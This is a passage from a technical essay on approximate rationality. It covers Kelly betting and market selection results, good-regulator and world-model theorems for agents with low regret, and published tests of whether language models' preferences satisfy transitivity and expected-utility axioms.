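If they start with equal wealth, 70% of the money is on heads. After heads, Ann's share of the total wealth falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 43%. After tails, it rises to 0.5 × 0.4/0.3 = 67%. In general,

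new share = old share × (trader's stake on the outcome / market's stake on the outcome),

where both stakes are fractions of wealth. The second factor is the trader's return divided by the market's.

Bayes' rule has the same form. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. After one head, the observer should give the 60% hypothesis a probability of 43%, which is Ann's share. The observer's initial probability of heads is 70%, which matches the 70p price of a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out this equivalence for traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience.

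Evidence favours the true hypothesis, so Ann's share of the wealth grows. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, she is about 35,000 times as rich as Ben.

### Equal saving rates

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 1992 that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the one whose stakes have the lowest relative entropy to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. A Kelly bettor's relative entropy is zero. So if a Kelly bettor is present, the wealth share of a trader whose stakes stay ε away from Kelly shrinks to zero at the rate given in Section 7.

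If there is no Kelly bettor, the trader closest to Kelly betting wins, however large its ε. Suppose we replace Ann with a trader who always splits money equally between heads and tails. This trader drives out Ben, and the price of a heads ticket settles at 50p, although heads comes up 60% of the time. If two traders tie for the lowest relative entropy, neither vanishes. Each holds almost all the wealth at times, and prices swing between their beliefs for ever.

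A market of near-Kelly traders can also lose ground to a new investment rule. *Evolutionary stable stock markets* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2005) shows that unless a stock market values shares by their expected relative dividends, some rule can enter with arbitrarily little wealth and gain market share.

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) define a trader's regret as its shortfall in log wealth compared with the best fixed stakes in hindsight. They prove that a trader survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. The learner in Section 7, whose estimate slowly approached 60%, does not survive against a Kelly bettor because its regret grows with the logarithm of time.

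A Bayesian who starts with a finite list of hypotheses survives if the list includes the truth, but not if it only comes close. Suppose the list contains only 59% and 70%, with equal initial weights. The Bayesian settles on 59% and loses about 0.0002 in log wealth per round. If exactly 60% of tosses come up heads, the slow learner overtakes this Bayesian after about 20,000 rounds.

A bettor with inaccurate beliefs can stake closer to Kelly than one with accurate beliefs. Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that, under the 1992 assumptions, the most accurate trader need not win if nobody maximises expected log wealth. The cautious bettor from Section 7, whose utility is −1/wealth, stakes only 10.1% of wealth on the 60% bet at even odds. An equally cautious bettor who wrongly believes that the chance of winning is 69% stakes almost exactly the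 Kelly amount. If both save at the same rate, the mistaken bettor's expected log wealth grows by 0.005 more per round than the accurate bettor's.

### When traders choose how much to save

This result reverses if the two cautious bettors choose their own saving rates. Suppose each gets utility −1/x from spending x in a round and maximises expected utility over an endless series of rounds. A discount factor just below 1 says how much utility in the next round counts compared with utility now. From the optimal rules in Blume and Easley's survey, a trader who believes that the chance of winning is q multiplies their wealth by

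√(2 × discount factor × q)

after a win, and by the same expression with 1 − q in place of q after a loss. The accurate bettor therefore outgrows the mistaken one by about 0.009 a round. The mistaken bettor expects to be richer and spends more now, so the accurate bettor saves about 1.4% more each round, which outweighs the 0.005 lost through timid stakes.

Sandroni found that, among equally patient traders, only those with correct expectations survive if some traders have them. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every economy with complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible state of the world, as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. For independent rounds, each trader has a survival index:

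ln(discount factor) − D(p‖q),

where p is the true distribution and q is the trader's belief. Anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes. The utility function doesn't appear in the index, so markets of this kind don't select for logarithmic utility.

What happens to a trader within ε of Kelly therefore depends on why it deviates. If a log-utility trader deviates because of a false belief, its index is lower by at least ε²/2, and it vanishes if an equally patient trader with correct beliefs is in the market. Greater patience can make up for the mistake. Believing that a 60% chance is 65% lowers a trader's index by only 0.0054, so a trader with this belief and a discount factor of 0.97 drives out an accurate trader with a factor of 0.96, and prices settle at the wrong probability.

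A trader who deviates from Kelly only in its attitude to risk may still survive. When total output varies, a cautious trader with correct beliefs keeps selling some of the risk to bolder traders. Its payoffs differ from a Kelly bettor's in every round, but it survives by saving more. This doesn't contradict the growth theorem in Section 7, because that theorem compares bettors who reinvest everything.

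Blume and Easley also report Condie's work on traders who follow the maxmin model from Section 3. These traders can survive alongside expected utility maximisers with accurate beliefs if total output is constant, but they don't affect prices in the long run. They vanish if total output is risky and the true probabilities lie strictly inside the range they consider.

Incomplete markets can reverse the outcome again. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can invest only in a single asset that doubles their money each round, but one of them believes it will triple. With the utility function in the example, a trader who expects a higher return saves more, so the optimist saves three eighths of their wealth each round and the accurate trader saves a quarter. The accurate trader can't bet against the optimist's mistake, and after nine rounds their share of the pair's wealth has fallen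 from a half to 2.5%. Both hold the same asset, so they earn the same return on their investments and ε can't explain the difference.

### Separating caution from saving

In ordinary expected utility, the curvature of the utility function determines both how much risk a trader accepts and how willingly they move spending between periods. That is why the accurate but cautious bettor saved enough to make up for their small bets. Recursive preferences have a separate parameter for each trait, and QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* says this separation is why traders with wrong beliefs can survive.

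Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studies an economy with two types of trader. For broad ranges of plausible parameters, the type with the less accurate beliefs either takes over or coexists with the other. This happens when risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (how willingly traders move spending between periods).

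The two cautious bettors show how this can happen. Their risk aversion is 2 and their elasticity is 1/2, so the condition narrowly fails. If we raise the elasticity to 1 and keep risk aversion at 2, both save the same fraction of their wealth whatever they believe, and the mistaken bettor again wins by 0.005 a round. The odds are fixed in this example, whereas prices adjust in Borovička's economy. Under these preferences, a small ε doesn't guarantee survival, even if the trader's beliefs are correct.

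### Shared and independent risks in biology

*The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2018) applies the same mathematics to organisms. Suppose 60% of years are wet and 40% are dry, and a plant must develop as a wet type or a dry type before the weather is known. It leaves five seeds if its type matches the weather and none otherwise.

A genotype that produces only wet types leaves an average of three seeds per plant, but it dies out in the first dry year. One that produces 60% wet types and 40% dry types averages only 2.6 seeds, but it grows by a factor of about 2.55 in a typical year and takes over the population. These proportions match the probabilities of wet and dry years regardless of how many seeds each type leaves, just as Kelly stakes do not depend on the odds. *The Physics of Life* (2025) credits Kelly with the first derivation of this strategy, which biologists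 call bet-hedging. A genotype that produces 65% wet types loses 0.0054 in log growth per generation, the same as the corresponding bettor.

Hedging is less useful when being the wrong type does less harm. If plants of the wrong type leave half as many seeds as those of the right type, the best proportion of wet types rises to 80%. If more than two thirds of years are wet, the best genotype produces only wet types. Selection for growth and selection for expected offspring then favour the same plants, so we can't tell from the plants' behaviour which kind of selection produced them.

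These results assume that all plants have the same weather. Bergstrom and Lachmann contrast drought, which largely affects a whole herd at once, with predation, which mostly strikes animals separately. If each plant instead has its own patch of ground, which is wet with probability 60% independently of the others, then in a large population about 60% of the all-wet plants succeed each year, and their number reliably triples. The hedging genotype multiplies by only 2.6, so its log growth is 0.14 lower per generation. Selection then favours the genotype with more expected offspring, because outcomes average out across plants within each generation, before growth compounds.

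For this to work, each generation must spread its gains over new independent risks, which bettors who keep their own winnings don't do. Suppose a million bettors each bet everything they have each round on their own coin, with a 60% chance of winning. After ten rounds, about 6,000 still have money, and the group is over four times as rich as a million Kelly bettors. After 50 rounds, the chance that any of them still has money is below 1 in 100,000. Blume and Easley use a similar comparison to reject the argument that badly informed traders can prosper as a group while each one's share of wealth shrinks to zero. The argument holds only if the number of traders goes to infinity before the number of rounds does.

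### Compounding and averaging in training

Suppose an AI agent trains on the 60% bet in episodes of ten rounds. It starts every episode with £1, and its reward is its final wealth. As in Section 1, staking everything gives the highest average reward, £6.19 against £1.48 for Kelly. An agent that goes broke starts the next episode with another £1, so training favours staking everything. If the reward were the logarithm of final wealth, the same training would favour Kelly.

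But the agent may not find the all-in strategy, because it pays off in only one episode in 165. A batch of 64 all-in episodes would contain no win about two thirds of the time.

Current methods for training language models also average across episodes. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) sets out the standard form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt, scores each answer relative to the others, and averages over prompts and answers. A high reward on one prompt doesn't increase what the model can stake on the next.

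A logarithmic objective can still come from the training algorithm. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that when every answer is either right or wrong, the classic REINFORCE algorithm maximises the average probability of a correct answer. Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers, approximately maximises the average logarithm of that probability. GRPO approximately maximises the average arcsine of the square root of that probability.

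The difference matters when a model can't do well on every question. Suppose the answer is A for 60% of questions and B for the rest, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. The best policy under REINFORCE or the arcsine is to always answer A. Under the logarithm, it is to answer A 60% of the time, which is the Kelly rule with probability in place of money, although the model is then right only 52% of the time. Davis and Recht note that all three objectives have the same optimum if the model can learn to answer every question correctly. None of these objectives gives the model a logarithmic utility for money.

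Training compounds gains the way wealth does if success multiplies the number of copies of a strategy and all the copies face the same luck. Suppose we run a large population of betting programs on the same coin and, after each toss, copy every program in proportion to its return. Each strategy's share of the population then follows the same rule as Ann's share of wealth, and the Kelly strategy wins. If each program has its own coin, or if we copy programs according to their average return over many tosses, the strategy of staking everything wins.

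Repeated multiplication alone doesn't always select Kelly bettors. Some learning algorithms multiply the probability of each strategy by exp(η × reward) after every round, where η sets the speed of learning. The rewards add up in the exponent, so the strategy with the highest average reward ends up with the highest probability. That strategy is Kelly betting only if the reward is the logarithm of the return.

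Selection can also change after training. A firm might train trading programs on average profit and then give each one an account in which it reinvests its own gains. Training would favour programs that bet more than a Kelly bettor would, and their accounts would later tend to shrink relative to a Kelly bettor's. The firm would end up with mostly Kelly-like programs only if training had produced some and the firm kept the accounts open long enough.

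## Low regret and the need for a world model

Kwa's third conjecture is that an approximately optimal regulator is equivalent to something that approximately models its environment. For a regulator with a single task, this is either false or trivially true, depending on what "equivalent" means. A more useful version holds for agents that do nearly as well as possible on many tasks. We can use their choices to estimate the probabilities that govern their environment, and the error shrinks as their regret falls and their tasks get longer.

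### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state, together with the regulator's action, determines an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means they vary as little as possible.

Suppose a greenhouse controller sets the heating according to the weather, and on frosty nights the temperature is sometimes 18°C and sometimes 20°C. If 20°C is the more common temperature overall, the controller could lower the entropy of the temperature by producing 20°C on every frosty night. An optimal controller therefore always produces the same temperature in the same weather. Two settings might produce that temperature, but switching between them at random would add unnecessary complexity. So the simplest optimal controller has one setting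 for each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from weather to settings a model.

This is a very weak sense of "model". If the greenhouse is so well insulated that the heating can stay off all year, "always off" counts as a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to infer. A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail, since a controller that freezes the plants to the same temperature every night produces an outcome with zero entropy. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, because they are unnecessarily complex. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), allows the outcome to be partly random.

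Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem is therefore not evidence that agents need one. Thobani holds that a model must make predictions about the system, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead treat the model as an observer's interpretation. In their theorem, an agent is a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this set and treat the list as the agent's belief. The belief is never false, because the joint state never leaves the set, but it may be trivial.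 If a heater that is always on happens to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C, its only belief is that the temperature is in that range.

### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth considers a regulator that receives only evidence about the state and maximises expected utility. An action's expected utility depends on the evidence only through the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given that evidence. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts the same way on any two pieces of evidence with the same posterior. It behaves as if it calculated the posterior and then acted on it, although it need not calculate the posterior.

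The approximate version of this result holds for every regulator, good or bad. Suppose a regulator reacts differently to several pieces of evidence that lead to the same posterior. Averaging those reactions doesn't change its expected utility, because any given action has the same expected utility after each of them. So some regulator that uses only the posterior always performs exactly as well, and in this sense Kwa's conjecture is trivially true.

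Wentworth's stronger result, the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, adds a memory. Suppose a gambler studies the evening sky, writes a note and forgets everything else. In the morning the gambler learns the price of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and uses the note to decide whether to buy. If any price up to £1 is possible, the note must distinguish a 60% chance of rain from a 70% chance, because at 65p the gambler should buy only in the second case. But distinguishing two skies that imply the same chance of rain would waste space. The note that allows perfect decisions with the least information therefore records only the probability of rain, in some code.

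The general theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator must store it until it acts.
- The regulator stores as little information as possible.
- Later information can pose enough different problems that any two different posteriors sometimes require different decisions.

The stored information must then match the posterior, up to relabelling. This result depends on the last condition, because if the ticket always cost 50p, the gambler would need to record only whether rain was more likely than not.

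A nearly optimal gambler can use less accurate probabilities. If the ticket's price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to £1, a gambler who acts on a probability q when the true chance is p loses (p − q)²/2 pounds on average. Rounding every probability to the nearest 10% therefore costs at most an eighth of a penny per ticket on average.

### Choices that reveal probabilities

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) gave the first version of the theorem that allows some regret. Their paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* showed that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if its regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to that environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead.

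They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent is given a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. Its regret is at most r if, for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least (1 − r) times the best possible chance.

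Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is to do one of two things:

- press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result. The door opens at most six times with probability 35%, so for k = 6 the robot should press right. It opens at most seven times with probability 62%, so for k = 7 the robot should press left. If we see an optimal robot switch from right to left at k = 7, we can infer that each push opens the door with a probability between about 64.5% and 74%.

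A robot with some regret may switch at the wrong k, but this limits how far the switch can be from the right place. If p is the true probability and d is the depth of the goal, Richens and colleagues show that the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − r))).

A goal's depth is its number of successive sub-goals. The first button counts as one, and each push adds two (getting to the door and pushing it, then the result), so 400 pushes have a depth of 801. At that depth, the error is at most 0.025 with r = 0.02, and at most 0.08 even with r = 0.9. So if an agent's regret stays below some fixed level under 1, we can use long enough goals to estimate every probability as accurately as we like.

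However, an agent can ignore rare events at any given depth. If a door opens on one push in a thousand, it has a 67% chance of staying shut through 400 pushes. The best choice is therefore to press left for every k, as it would be if the door were permanently locked.

One-step goals reveal even less. To have the best chance of opening the door with its next action, the robot only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all one-step goals places no limits on any of these probabilities.

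They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however much training data it had, so r was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. Their average error fell roughly as 1/√d, where d was the greatest depth at which the agent kept its average regret within 0.04.

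### Average regret and random choices

Nayebi proves a theorem for average regret that also covers agents that choose at random. It starts from a lemma about two options, L and R, whose chances of success are u_L and u_R. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, its regret is

r = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

For the door with k = 6, the chances are 35% and 65%, so the relative gap is 0.46. A robot that presses the wrong button 10% of the time has a regret of 0.046.

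In reverse, the lemma says that an agent with low regret rarely makes the wrong choice, except in near-ties. In the either-or goals, the two chances add up to 1. If the better one is at least 1/2 + γ, then

w ≤ r/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

To estimate the door's probability from n pushes, we add up the robot's probabilities of pressing right for every k from 0 to n, subtract a half and divide by n. The optimal robot presses right for the seven values from 0 to 6, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. Nayebi's Theorem 1 applies the same procedure to every combination of starting state, action and next state. If r is now the average regret over all these goals, then

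average error ≤ t/√n + r/c + a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). We can choose any γ between 0 and 1/2. With γ = 1/4, t is 1.73 and c is 2/3. For n = 400 and r = 0.02, the first two terms are 0.087 and 0.03, so the bound is about 0.12. The constants in the proof make the last term less than 0.01.

The first term comes from near-ties. If a door opens on half of all pushes, the number of openings in 400 pushes has a standard deviation of 10. Nayebi's proof allows for about 35 values of k at which neither option has a 75% chance. The robot might choose wrongly at all of them, which would shift the estimate by 35/400, or about 0.09. The actual number of such values is about 13, so a sharper inequality would reduce this term to about 0.03.

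Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, because an agent with an average regret of 0.02 could fail completely on 2% of the goals.

When there are many states, the averaging also allows an agent that knows nothing about its environment to have low regret. After any action, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 50 states they average 0.02. Suppose an agent always presses left and then wanders at random until it has made its 400 attempts. On each goal, its regret is at most the chance of more than k successes. Adding up these chances over k gives the expected number of successes, so the average regret for a transition is less than that transition's probability. Over all transitions, the average regret is less than 0.02.

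Theorem 1 still holds for this agent, because estimating every probability as zero gives an average error of 0.02. So a bound of 0.12 is informative only for environments with few states. We could close the loophole by choosing the goals so that each button is often clearly the right one. Nayebi imposes a condition of this kind, but only for environments that the agent can't fully observe.

### When the agent cannot see everything

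A robot with a camera may be unable to tell two corridors apart, so what it should do can depend on what it saw earlier. In this setting, Nayebi has the agent bet on whether a given series of actions would lead to a given observation. We again consider only the clear tests, on which one answer has a probability of at least 1/2 + γ. On these, the agent's average probability of backing the wrong answer is at most r/c divided by the share of tests that are clear. With r = 0.02, γ = 1/4 and half the tests clear, this bound is 6%.

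These bets don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the best bet is the same on every test but the probabilities differ. To recover them, we have to offer the agent a choice between the event and lotteries with known chances, much like the gambler's tickets at different prices. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most

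2r + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and r = 0.02, the typical error could be as large as 0.21. Reducing r to 0.001 lowers this bound to 0.07. As with Kelly stakes in Section 7, low regret constrains the agent only weakly, because the bound depends on the square root of the regret.

Nayebi also shows what the agent has to remember. Suppose the door ahead opens at least 75% of the time in one corridor and at most 25% of the time in the other, but the robot's memory doesn't record which corridor it entered. It must then bet the same way in both, so its chances of being wrong in the two corridors add up to 1. If a fraction a of the tests are like this, the average regret is at least ac/2, which is a/3 when γ = 1/4. A robot with an average regret of 0.02 can therefore lack the memory it needs in at most 6% of the tests.

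If no test depends on which corridor the robot entered, it can forget the corridor without performing worse. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states when none of its goals depends on the difference.

Exact transition probabilities also do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a door opens half the time, whether the robot pushes or pulls. A coin toss before each attempt might decide whether the door is locked, or it might decide which of the two actions will work. If a push fails, a pull would also have failed in the first case but would have worked in the second, even though the transition probabilities are the same in both.

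Nayebi describes some further results as selection for modularity and for variables resembling "functional primitives of emotion". The theorems are narrower, requiring the agent's memory to preserve the distinctions that each group of tests depends on, including any change of circumstances that reverses the best bet. They don't require a separate module for each group.

### Does the agent contain the model?

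The method of Richens and colleagues takes only the agent's policy as input, so the policy must contain the information about the environment. But a lookup table can contain this information. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are about 800,000 either-or goals with 400 attempts. From a table that listed the right button for each goal, we could recover all 2,000 transition probabilities to within the error bound. Yet the table would make no predictions and wouldn't help with a new kind of goal. It would fail Thobani's test for a model, though Thobani proposed that test before this theorem and aimed it at earlier ones.

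An agent with limited memory couldn't store such a table. It could store just the k at which to switch buttons for each transition, but those 2,000 numbers are the transition probabilities in rounded form. Limited memory therefore makes an internal model more likely, as in Wentworth's theorem. The regret theorems don't assume limited memory, and combining them with Wentworth's theorem would give a stronger case that the model is inside the agent.

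Even then, the agent might not use the model to plan. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model. Researchers can look for a model that the agent uses by finding internal activity that represents the environment's state, changing that activity, and checking whether the agent acts as if the environment had changed. This can also reveal a model that the behavioural method misses, for example in an agent that understands its environment but plans badly.

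The recovered model depends less on the observer than the one in Virgo and colleagues' theorem. Two observers who agree on the states, the actions and the bound on regret will recover nearly the same probabilities, because both sets must be close to the true ones. Representation theorems for expected utility give no such guarantee, and Richens and colleagues point out that these theorems can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. If an agent instead does nearly as well as possible according to its own mistaken model, the method recovers that mistaken model.

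All these theorems assume the agent is competent at many goals, so a thermostat that does one job perfectly doesn't qualify. The robot also has to press a button before trying the door. If it could push the door a few hundred times first, it could start out knowing nothing and still choose well.

The theorems also take the goal as given. A planner works out what to do from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a model. Richens and colleagues infer the model from behaviour and a goal, so we can't use their theorem to find out which goal an agent has. A robot that presses the right button for any goal we give it may pursue no goal when left alone, and two robots with the same accurate model of the door may have opposite goals for it.

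## How close trained systems come

The theorems so far take a measured deviation as their input. Language models score well on many consistency tests, but few of the published scores can serve as that input, because most are averages over similar questions and most of the theorems need the largest deviation. The clearest exception concerns probabilities rather than preferences. Two economists calculated how much a bookmaker could extract from the forecasts of 15 models, and Section 6's theorem applies directly to their results.

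### Transitivity

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked each question repeatedly in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility and is closely related to the Boltzmann model.

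In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with 25% when preferences are set by coin toss. Fox and Sudakov's theorem in Section 4 applies to this share, but 1% is too high for its bound to be informative. With 500 outcomes, 1% of triples is about 207,000, and the theorem then allows about 275,000 reversals, more than twice the number of pairs. The theorem becomes informative when the share is below 0.05%, and showing this with 95% confidence would require sampling about 6,000 triples and finding no cycles.

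Testing the ranking directly is easier. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities of the same kind to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and used them to predict choices left out of the fit. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. Accuracy averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%. Fox and Sudakov's theorem could guarantee 94.4% only if fewer than about one triple in 150,000 were cyclic, so the direct test is far more informative here.

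Some recorded preference cycles are only noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a model's choice is a distribution over two answers, and variation alone doesn't make the model irrational.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests transitivity by two standards that allow for noise. Under the first, a model that usually picks a over b and b over c must also usually pick a over c. Under the second, each choice must follow a transitive ranking drawn at random, as in the random utility models of Section 6. Among ten Llama models, only the chat and instruct versions, which have extra training to follow instructions, failed either standard, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct failed both. These pass-or-fail results don't measure how far a model is from meeting a standard. For the second standard, Nascimento's theorem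 would measure that distance as the total error that remains under the best mixture of rankings.

A mixture of rankings may also describe some models better than a single ranking does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports this for individual models' repeated choices.

### Order, wording and forced choice

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested 12 models in June 2026, all without step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt offered portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation. The table shows scores for six of the models, where 1 is perfect.

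| Model | Transitivity | Ignoring a worse third option | Treating identical options equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |

The last column comes from prompts in which both portfolios were the same. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, which means they almost always picked the same label. This bias does no harm when the options are identical, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly tied. The transitivity scores come from answers averaged over both orders, which removes the bias.

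Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options too. If a model always answers "A" when two outcomes are close, its averaged answers are 50–50 and it looks indifferent, although anyone who asked once would get a firm answer that depends on the order. A user who asks one question in one order may therefore see a larger deviation than an ε calculated from averaged answers. Chambers and Echenique's theorems don't apply to that case, because they assume that equivalent descriptions get the same answer.

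Mazeika and colleagues found in their own checks that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, and when they changed the punctuation, relabelled the options or added long passages of unrelated computer code. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. But a correlation over many outcomes can stay high while outcomes with similar utilities swap order, and it doesn't give the size of the largest change, which the theorems need.

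The third column of the table reports a test of Luce's condition from Section 5, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. (This condition is usually called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from VNM independence.) The experimenters recorded the exact scores that the open-weight models gave each answer, so they could calculate the largest change in log odds between menus, which is the ε in Section 5's approximate version of Luce's theorem. The published index is an average, so it doesn't give ε.

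Forced choice also hides incompleteness. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that may only answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) had to leave Claude out of part of its analysis because Claude stayed mostly neutral on the basic prompts. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) allowed the answer "Indifferent". When offered a choice between $20 and $30, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B wrote that it had no personal preferences and should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "$30".

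For a better test, based on Section 4, we could let the model decline to choose, then improve one option in small steps until the model accepts it. The size of the improvement needed would show whether the gap is a just-noticeable difference or something larger.

Asking for amounts instead of choices reveals more inconsistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. They measured how far the answers were from the best-fitting utility function and found large, persistent inconsistencies. These are judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't show what the models prefer. But the same method could supply the ε in Section 4's one-line theorem, which is the largest mismatch around any three options when we ask how much each swap is worth.

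### Independence and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the expected utility of its prizes. The average gap was smaller in more capable models, both for these lotteries and for events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates winning.

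This gap resembles δ, which appears in the conclusion of Theorem 1, rather than ε. But δ is a maximum, measured in the probability of winning the best prize, whereas the Thurstonian scale depends on how noisy the choices are. The fit could therefore show a gap where none exists, as with the cubed utility in Section 2.

Tak and colleagues tested all four VNM axioms and found that models came closer to satisfying them when they reasoned before answering. But their independence test is much easier than the Allais choices. In their example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, and either option pays $10 otherwise. The first option is never worse, and the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. The prospect-theory agent from Section 2 would pass this test, even though its ε is above 0.06.

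They also gave Qwen3-4B choices between sure sums and gambles without telling it what to maximise. With reasoning switched on, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. An agent that always maximises expected money satisfies independence exactly. But the gambles' expected values were all at least 5% above or below the sure sum, so the test could miss a deviation of about 3.5 percentage points in the chance of winning at which the model values the two options equally. The result also depended on the prompt. When told to act afraid, the model almost never gambled.

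Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and 360 people on variations of three pairs of lotteries. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected money. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Conversational models also changed their choices when the lotteries appeared in a different order or as losses instead of gains. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning produces much of the difference, so this training may select for behaviour close to expected utility maximisation.

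A correlation over three pairs of lotteries doesn't give a value for ε. Ge and colleagues asked each question only ten times, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a model that gave the same answer all ten times could still give the other answer about a quarter of the time.

In a different set of gambles, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that prospect theory best described eight of nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 83.5% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 10.8% of those with a lower one. GPT-4o mini took 53.6% of the gambles with a lower expected value. Part of prospect theory's advantage may come from a curved utility for money, which is compatible with independence. Only the distortion of probabilities violates independence, so calculating deviations like those in Section 2 would require each model's fitted probability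 curve.

That calculation works only if prospect theory fits the model well. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory fits larger models better than smaller ones, and that for some small models the estimates fall at the edge of the permitted range.

The Allais choices are a poor way to measure ε. The early test *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* found that a version of GPT-3.5 violated independence in the opposite direction to people, but counting violations does not separate noise from bias, as Section 5 showed. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses the alternative of finding out what each lottery is worth to the subject.

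Asking a model to price gambles may not reveal a single utility function u. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports results from 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people do. If a model's choices and prices disagree, no single u describes both, and we have to decide which behaviour to predict.

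The price list in Section 2 consists only of choices, so the model never has to name a price. Finding a lottery's equivalent chance to within one percentage point takes about seven choices if each one halves the remaining range. Calculating one deviation requires three such values, or about 21 choices before any repeats. Tak and colleagues already use a similar list in their continuity test, with steps of five percentage points, but they tell the model to maximise money.

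If the largest deviation over all lotteries on the 500 outcomes were 0.01, the halving argument in Section 3 would give a δ of at most 0.09. A finite sample of lotteries could only suggest that the largest deviation is this small, and the sample should include lotteries with many prizes.

### Choices from a budget

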